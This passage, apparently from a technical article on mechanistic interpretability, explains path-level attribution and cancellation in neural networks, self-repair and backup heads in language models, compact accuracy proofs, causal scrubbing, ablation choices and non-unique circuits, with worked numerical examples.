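Patching gives better evidence that the opposing paths have real effects. For each of the 100 combinations, Liu and colleagues replaced the signals on all the silent neuron's positive paths with those from a black image, then did the same for its negative paths and for all its paths together. The effects closely matched the totals predicted from the path contributions. For the 100 strongest paths, they patched each path while randomly setting other first-layer neurons to their baseline values. The path contributions differed from the patching effects by much less than those effects typically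 varied between settings.

So blocking the negative paths raises the logit by about the predicted amount. These tests don't show whether the subtraction helps the network classify digits. Testing that would require measuring accuracy as well.

The whole network has about 1.6 billion paths from input pixels to each logit, and fewer than 0.1% of them are enough to account for half of the output. The corresponding share is about 1% of the edges in a layer and close to 10% of the neurons. Paths look much sparser by this measure, but the absolute number of paths is far larger. Ten percent of 128 neurons is about 13, whereas 0.1% of 1.6 billion paths is 1.6 million, so a path-level account may be more specific but is too long to read.

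### Changing the baseline

To test whether the cancellation came mainly from using a black image as the baseline, Liu and colleagues also tried a grey image, a white image, and the average of the MNIST validation images. The silent neuron's positive and negative totals changed little, and the strongest paths mostly stayed the same, with an overlap of about 0.8 or more. The neuron's small net contribution changed somewhat.

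The cancellation ratio is less stable than either of its parts because the net contribution is in the denominator. If the positive paths contribute 10 and the negative ones −9.5, the ratio is 39. Changing the negative total to −9 lowers the ratio to 19, although the paths are almost the same.

On a few images, nearly all the silent neuron's paths changed sign when the baseline changed. This happens when the neuron's activation on the image lies between its activations on the two baselines. For example, if the activation is 0 on the black image, 0.5 on the digit and 1 on the grey image, it rises from the black baseline to the digit and falls from the grey baseline to the digit. All the downstream paths then switch between raising and lowering the logit, because the contributions explain a different change in the same network's output.

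The researchers similarly tested a network trained to predict the responses of cells in a mouse retina. Biologists already know that inhibition in the retina cancels excitation in uniform parts of an image, which leaves the edges. Across 36 cells, the median cancellation ratio was 6.2 with an average image as the baseline, 8.2 with a grey one and 6.4 with a black one. Cancellation appeared with every baseline, though the amount varied by about a third.

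### Head pairs in a vision transformer

Liu and colleagues also applied path contribution to ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images. They chose two blocks and sorted all the paths into four groups by whether each path went through an attention head or skipped the heads in each block. With 12 heads per block, the group that uses a head in both blocks contains 144 head pairs. Each pair covers many paths because it includes every route through the rest of the network.

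For blocks 1 and 5, the positive and negative contributions of these pairs largely cancelled in all four image classes tested. But the pairs were fairly unimportant even before cancellation, because their separate contributions were small compared with those of paths that use a head in only one of the two blocks.

The pattern of positive and negative pairs changed from image to image, and parts of it reversed sign within the same class. It also depended on which blocks were chosen. For blocks 1 and 10, nearly all the output came from paths that skipped the heads in both blocks. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know what the patterns mean. They ran their patching tests on the MNIST network, so there is less evidence here that the opposing terms have separate effects.

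### Opposing heads and self-repair in language models

Language models also contain components that lower the correct answer's score, such as the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that late MLP layers similarly tend to lower the score of the most likely token. It also reports that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might encourage a model to develop backups.

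*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures this compensation for single attention heads. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

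Some self-repair is ordinary cancellation between paths. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a logit, and a later component that reads its output subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the earlier component removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. By the definition, the self-repair is 0.7x, although no backup component has replaced the lost contribution. The two removed paths contribute x and −0.7x, so their cancellation ratio is 1.7/0.3, or about 5.7.

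Rushing and Nanda found MLP neurons that behave like the later component. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

Another part of self-repair comes from layer normalization. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If S is the scale before ablation and S′ the scale after it, and no later head or MLP changes its output, then

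change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

This is a considerable side effect of the ablation. On the tokens where a head contributed most, normalization offset around 30% of the head's direct contribution, on average across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this number as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap extreme percentages. Freezing the normalization during ablation prevents the effect.

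Backup heads are different because they change their behaviour when other heads are missing. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed GPT-2 small's three name movers. The logit difference between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

To test whether this rise kept the logit difference up, they removed the name movers again and held the backup heads' outputs at their values from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about half the rise in the backups' direct contribution, so other components may have partly compensated in turn.

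When Gong and colleagues kept the normalization scale fixed, the increase in the backups' ablation effects was still about 80% as large, so normalization explains little of this case.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10. These heads attend to the name that the name movers have written and lower its logit, so when the name movers are removed, they attend less to it and lower its logit less. The backup heads instead attend more to the name after the removal and raise its logit. A sum over frozen paths leaves out both of these changes in attention.

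Ablating heads one at a time can miss such backups. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of ablating each head twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for random guessing. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

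This method may be less useful elsewhere. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In all eight other models, the induction heads it selected completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair is common on general text in several model families but varies widely between tokens. In some cases, ablating a useful head raised the correct logit. They conclude that ablation can usually still identify the most important heads, because repair is incomplete and a few heads matter far more than the rest. The measured size of a head's effect is less reliable.

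### Cancellation in random directions

If a network cancels a particular kind of information on purpose, changes that carry this information should cancel more than random changes of the same size. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* makes this comparison. Its author, Kaixiang Shu, divides the effect of a small change at an intermediate layer into four groups of paths. For transformers, he uses the earlier grouping by attention and MLP blocks. If t₁ to t₄ are the groups' contributions, the interference ratio is

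R = (Σ t_i)² / Σ t_i²

If the contributions have fixed sizes and random signs, R averages 1. Values below 1 mean that the groups cancel, and values above 1 mean that they reinforce each other. The terms 1, 1, −0.6 and −0.4 from the two-layer example give R = 1/2.52 = 0.40.

Shu changed the background texture in photographs of birds, found the direction in which this moved the hidden activations, and compared it with random directions in four image classifiers:

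| Model | R for background change | R for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.75 | 1.38 |
| Swin-T | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Only ViT-B/16 shows strong cancellation, and its groups of paths cancel just as much for random directions as for the background change. The low value therefore reflects how these groups combine in general, and isn't evidence that the network specifically subtracts background information. Swin-T is also a transformer but doesn't show strong cancellation, so being a transformer isn't enough to produce it.

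The result also depends on how one groups the paths. Dividing the same derivative in ViT-B/16 by depth, instead of by attention and MLP blocks, raised R for the background change from 0.28 to 0.41. In another image classifier, the average R for background changes was 9.3 across 512 separate channels, but 0.91 when Shu combined the channels into two groups by the sign of their output weights.

A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose ten channels contribute +1 each and five contribute −1 each. Treating the channels separately gives R = 25/15 = 1.67, but grouping them by sign gives two terms, +10 and −5, and R = 25/125 = 0.2. The cancellation ratio is 3 in both cases, because merging terms with the same sign doesn't change it.

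Shu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on a task that requires tracking which person has which attribute. The change at the intermediate layer concerned whether two people shared an attribute. Its effects cancelled slightly more than the effects of random changes, with R lower by 0.03 in Qwen and 0.05 in Llama. Separating a chosen set of neurons from the rest of the last MLP layer increased these differences to 0.11 and 0.17. The broad groups had hidden some cancellation specific to this information, though the amount is still modest.

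Shu then tested whether components labelled as opposing the effect actually oppose it when the model runs. Using 16 pairs of names, he chose two heads in each model that seemed to promote the effect of a change and two that seemed to oppose it. On 256 new pairs, he reduced the heads' responses to the change by 10%. If the labels are right, weakening the promoting heads should reduce the overall effect, and weakening the opposing heads should increase it.

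Both predictions held in both models. When Shu changed actual words in the prompt, weakening the opposing heads increased the effect by 0.018 logits in Qwen and 0.070 in Llama, while weakening the promoting heads reduced it by 0.043 and 0.059. These changes are small, as expected from a 10% reduction in two heads, but they come from full runs of the model and don't depend on adding up path terms.

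The same units can raise one output and lower another. In ViT-B/16, Shu weakened the response of 384 MLP neurons to a background change and measured two logit differences in the same run. The background's effect on the difference between American coot and brambling grew, while its effect on the difference between black swan and ruffed grouse shrank. Weakening a second set of 384 neurons had the opposite effects. The average changes were tiny, at most 0.0004 logits, but they had the same signs on 264 images that Shu had not used to choose the neurons.

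## How to tell whether the chosen paths explain the behaviour

Explaining a behaviour with a few paths implies that the other paths don't matter for it. An experimenter can test this by replacing what the other paths carry and checking whether the behaviour persists. The result depends on the replacement, and the strictest test uses the one that disrupts the behaviour most.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

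In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this choice, which they call pessimal ablation, to prove lower bounds on accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer attention-only transformers, each with one head and a 32-dimensional residual stream, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models gave the right answer on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

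Leaving out positions, the logits at the last position, which holds the token q, are

D(q) + Σ_j α_j V(t_j)

D(q) is the direct path, V(t_j) is the effect on the logits when the head attends to token t_j, and α_j is the attention weight. Each part has a simple role in the trained models:

- The attention score hardly depends on q and rises by 1.24 on average when the source number rises by 1. The head therefore gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one.
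- V copies the attended number. This is reliable for numbers above about 6, and only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of smaller ones.
- The direct path and the position terms contribute very little.

To turn this account into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a program that calculates a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights, and show that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy for any model with this architecture. They measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy without using any understanding of the model.

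The path expansion makes a much shorter proof possible. Let v_c and d_c be the amounts by which the head's output and the direct path favour the right answer over a wrong answer c. The attention weights add up to one, so the total margin is Σ_j α_j (v_c(t_j) + d_c(q)). Each α_j is e^(s_j) divided by the same positive number, where s_j is the attention score, so the margin has the same sign as

Σ_j e^(s_j) (v_c(t_j) + d_c(q))

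For a given largest number and last number, each term depends on only one source token. Suppose the input is 5, 3, 9, 7 and the terms are −2, −0.5, 20 and −1. Replacing the 3 with another 5 lowers the total from 16.5 to 15. So if the model is right on 5, 5, 9, 7 and 3, 3, 9, 7, it must be right on the original input too. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. There are about 180,000 of these, ignoring order, and the proof assumes the worst order.

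The cost of this proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. To go below that, Gross and colleagues bound the parts separately. For example, they take the worst direct-path contribution over all last tokens and use it for every input. They tried 100 variants of this approach, which makes 102 proof strategies in all. These are some of the average results:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
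|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified QK table | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified QK table and direct path | 61.0% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step described below | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. Going below cubic reduces the number of operations by only another factor of 8 to 16 in a model this small, and loses at least 25 points.

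Bounding terms separately gives a loose bound when the terms cancel. Suppose one term is 10 in case A and 0 in case B, and a second term is within 1 of −10 in case A and within 1 of 0 in case B. Their sum is never below −1. But the first term's minimum is 0, in case B, and the second's is −11, in case A, so adding the separate minimums gives a bound of −11. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the second term's average for each case into the first term. The first term is then 0 in both cases and the remainder is at least −1, so the bound is exact. In the table, this step raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

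Small unexplained errors cause a similar problem. The QK table is close to a single simple component, about 620 times as large as the next one. But the table is a product of four matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the accuracy they could guarantee became trivial, because a proof has to cover the worst way the errors could combine. Each multiplication adds up 32 products. If the products had errors of equal size and random sign, the total error would typically be about 5.7 times a single error, but it could be as much as 32 times. Over three multiplications, this difference grows to a factor of about 180. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why these errors stay small in practice. The problem would be worse in deeper networks, whose long paths multiply many more matrices.

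The bounds reflect how well the account fits. Among proofs of the same kind, bounds tended to be tighter for models whose QK table was closer to a single component. Running the model on every input gives the tightest bound without requiring any understanding, so a tight bound is evidence of understanding only when the proof is also short. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a joint test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

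Later researchers extended the method to a transformer trained on modular addition and to models of more general group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations gave better bounds for these models too, but that people still have to write the proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that a mechanism observed on one input holds for a limited range of changes around that input, rather than for all inputs. Sequential methods fail after one layer, so the paper linearizes the whole stack of blocks once, at the input, which lets it handle pretrained transformers.

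### Causal scrubbing

A milder test replaces the other paths' signals with those from a random text. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns this into a general method. A hypothesis about a network implies that certain activations could come from other inputs without changing the behaviour, so the experimenter swaps in activations from those inputs and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

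*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The hypothesis is a set of paths into the two heads. As in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' path test, the chosen paths get the real text and the rest all get the same other text. The paper measures the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to help.

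The model's loss on these tokens is 0.160. It rises to 0.213 when the induction heads receive only the other text. A hypothesis scores 0% if it leaves the loss at 0.213 and 100% if it brings it back to 0.160. The basic hypothesis is the textbook induction circuit. The researchers tested it and four refinements, first separately for the induction heads' queries, keys and values and then for all three together:

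| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads unrestricted for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, describe what three of those heads do for the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

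In every row, the combined score is within about one point of the product of the three separate scores. For the basic hypothesis, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. A hypothesis can therefore look acceptable when each input is tested separately but fail when all three are tested together.

The last two rows show a tradeoff between fit and detail. Three of the first-layer heads often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. These copies have the same embedding, so each head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current token. The last hypothesis includes this claim for the queries and scores 86%. The one before it scores 91% but makes no claim about what the heads do. A hypothesis that every path matters would score 100% but wouldn't explain the behaviour.

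Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got lower scores for similar hypotheses, at most 73.5%. Part of the difference may be because they compared the loss on every token, whereas errors in opposite directions can cancel in a score based on average loss.

A high percentage of recovered loss can also overstate how well a hypothesis explains the behaviour. If a model answers yes-or-no questions with a loss near 0, and scrambling its inputs raises the loss to 5, then a hypothesis that recovers 80% of the increase still leaves a loss of about 1. That is worse than the loss of 0.69 from giving each answer a probability of one half.

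### What to put in place of a removed path

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders) lists six choices an experimenter makes when ablating, such as whether to remove nodes, edges or whole paths, and what to replace them with. The seven earlier studies it compares each used a different combination.

The main example is the 26-head circuit for identifying indirect objects, whose 87% score came from replacing head outputs with averages at chosen token positions. Removing edges instead of heads, with the same averages and positions, raised the median score to well over 100%. This is a concern because the original researchers described the circuit in terms of edges, so the edge test fits their claim best. Scores fell when the replacement values came from single comparison prompts instead of averages, or when ablation covered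 every token position. They rose with the number of prompts in the average.

The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 4.5/5 = 90%, but averaging the two percentages gives 112.5%. The original study averaged first, and averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores. Scores on single prompts varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

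Different ablations can test different claims. Miller and colleagues examined a small transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of x's so far in a string. One of its edges carries only positional information, which is the same for all strings of a given length. Replacing the edge's signal with zero destroys this information, so by this test the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with the signal from another string of the same length changes nothing, so by this test the edge can be left out. Three automatic search methods appeared to make mistakes on such models, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the search.

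Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Ablation deletes the component's information about the input, and the replacement value can also give later components false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a component outputs 9 on half the inputs and 11 on the rest, and the loss is the squared error in this number. Replacing the output with its average, 10, gives a loss of 1. Using the value from a random input gives an average loss of 2, and using zero gives 101. All three replacements remove the same information, so the loss above 1 comes from spoofing.

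They therefore replace a component with whatever constant gives the lowest loss, which they find by gradient descent. No other replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average. A random replacement has a loss equal to the average over the constants it might take, and an average can't be below the minimum. Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, measuring loss by the KL divergence from the full model. The table gives each loss as a multiple of the loss with the optimal constant:

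| Replacement | Ablating the median component | Best circuit with 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal constant | 1 | 1 |
| Matched comparison prompt | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Random prompt from the task | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Zero | 9.0 | not compared |

The choice also affects how good the known circuit looks. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% below that of the circuit found by hand. With the other replacements, circuits smaller than the manual one had a loss 84–85% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, because the researchers who found the circuit by hand had studied the mechanism in detail. Their inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the manual circuit is nearly right. Optimal constants are also fitted to the task, so a low loss shows how well the remaining paths could do with that help. It doesn't show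 how much the model normally relies on the removed paths.

### Rival circuits for the same task

More than one circuit can pass such a test. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits that work when all other edges carry zeros. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

For the indirect-object task, this gave two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name higher on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. On eight other benchmarks, which test grammar and completing code documentation, the overlap between such pairs was 5.1–11.0%. Other search methods were unstable too. Changing the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer changed the circuits it found, and changing only the names in the prompts changed the circuits found by edge attribution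 patching.

Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to chance, but it is about twice what chance would produce. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's 32,491 edges. Twenty circuits from repeated searches, averaging 929 edges each, had 11 edges in common, while random sets of this size would almost certainly have none. A circuit made of only these 11 edges was over 90% accurate.

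Three of them were enough for 86.7%. They form a single path from the input through the first MLP layer to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output. Earlier work classified 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. One possible explanation is that, with nothing reaching its queries and keys, the head attends equally to all positions. The repeated name then contributes twice, so the head lowers its logit twice as much and the other name ends up with the higher logit. If so, this path gets the right answer by a very different method from the full model's.

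Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges aren't essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, although removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When they banned all three from the search, they found no circuit above 80% accuracy for the whole task, but they did find good circuits for each order of the names separately. If the order is fixed, the right name is always the first one mentioned or always the second, so a circuit could solve the task without detecting which name is repeated. These separate circuits are therefore weak evidence that the original task can be solved without the three edges.

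### The non-uniqueness theorem

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about when rival circuits must exist. Suppose that the effects of edges on the logits add up. Each edge e then has a list s_e of its effects on the D numbers that a test measures, and a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' lists. Let B be the largest effect of any single edge on any of these numbers. The rest is a counting argument:

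1. A circuit with s of the model's E edges can change each number by at most sB in either direction.
2. Divide the range of each number into steps of size δ. This gives at most K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ cells.
3. There are C(E, s) circuits with s edges. If this is more than K, at least two of them fall in the same cell, so their effects differ by no more than δ on every number.
4. If the average cell contains more circuits than could all overlap heavily with one another, some pair in a cell must have little overlap.
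5. If both circuits' logits are also within half the full model's margin between its first and second choice, both give the same answers as the full model.

Several assumptions limit how far the proof applies to real transformers. It leaves out normalization and treats the effect of removing edges as nearly linear, although the removals are large and MLP layers are nonlinear. Steps 1 to 4 show only that two circuits resemble each other, and both could be wrong. Step 5 assumes that they are close to the full model, which the counting doesn't establish.

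The count must also be very large. The proof treats each head or MLP layer as one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits with 78 edges. If δ equals B, there are 157 cells per number, so step 3 guarantees a matching pair only when the test measures at most 20 numbers, such as the logit difference on 20 prompts. Rival circuits may well exist when the test measures more numbers, but the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

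### Why a faithful circuit can still be an explanation

Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as a real, causally relevant way of doing the task within the model, but they reject the claim that it is the only mechanism.

A lenient test also makes it easier for several different circuits to pass. Suppose ten paths each add 1 to a logit difference, and a constant adds −2.5. The full model's difference is 7.5, and any three paths give 0.5, which is still positive. We can therefore choose three circuits that share no paths and are each 100% accurate. None explains the model's confidence, since each recovers only 7% of the logit difference. A better account is that ten similar paths all raise the logit difference, which is consistent with several different circuits passing the test.

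Some of Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They ran another method, edge pruning, on the indirect-object task from several random starting points. When the circuits had to match the full model's whole output distribution, every pair overlapped by at least 34%. When they only had to get the task right, the lowest overlap was 6.4%. They suggest that the stricter goal keeps edges that the task doesn't need. But the stricter goal seems more appropriate if the aim is to explain what the model computes, and not merely how it could choose between two names.

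A faithful circuit can also be tested on predictions that its faithfulness score doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues' account of the S-inhibition heads predicted what would happen when they reversed the position information those heads carry. An equally accurate rival circuit might predict a different result, so such an intervention could distinguish the two accounts when a single faithfulness score can't. Compact proofs don't require a unique account, since two different accounts can each give a valid bound.

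### When path accounts passed and failed

On Max-of-4, the path account gave a strong guarantee when the proof multiplied out the tables and kept related terms together. Bounding many small errors independently gave only a trivial guarantee. The induction account came close to the model's loss only after it included several first-layer heads and three tokens of context. The indirect-object circuit passed its tests on average when replacements preserved what its prompts have in common, but it did not pass reliably on single prompts.

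Exact verification at the scale of GPT-2 has so far required changing the model. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used a model with simpler attention and activation functions, removed its normalization after training, and replaced the attention heads remaining in the circuit with short programs. He constructed a three-edge circuit for closing quotation marks that passed a formal check. For a bracket version of the task, the circuit extracted from the model was exact only when it kept all 144 heads.
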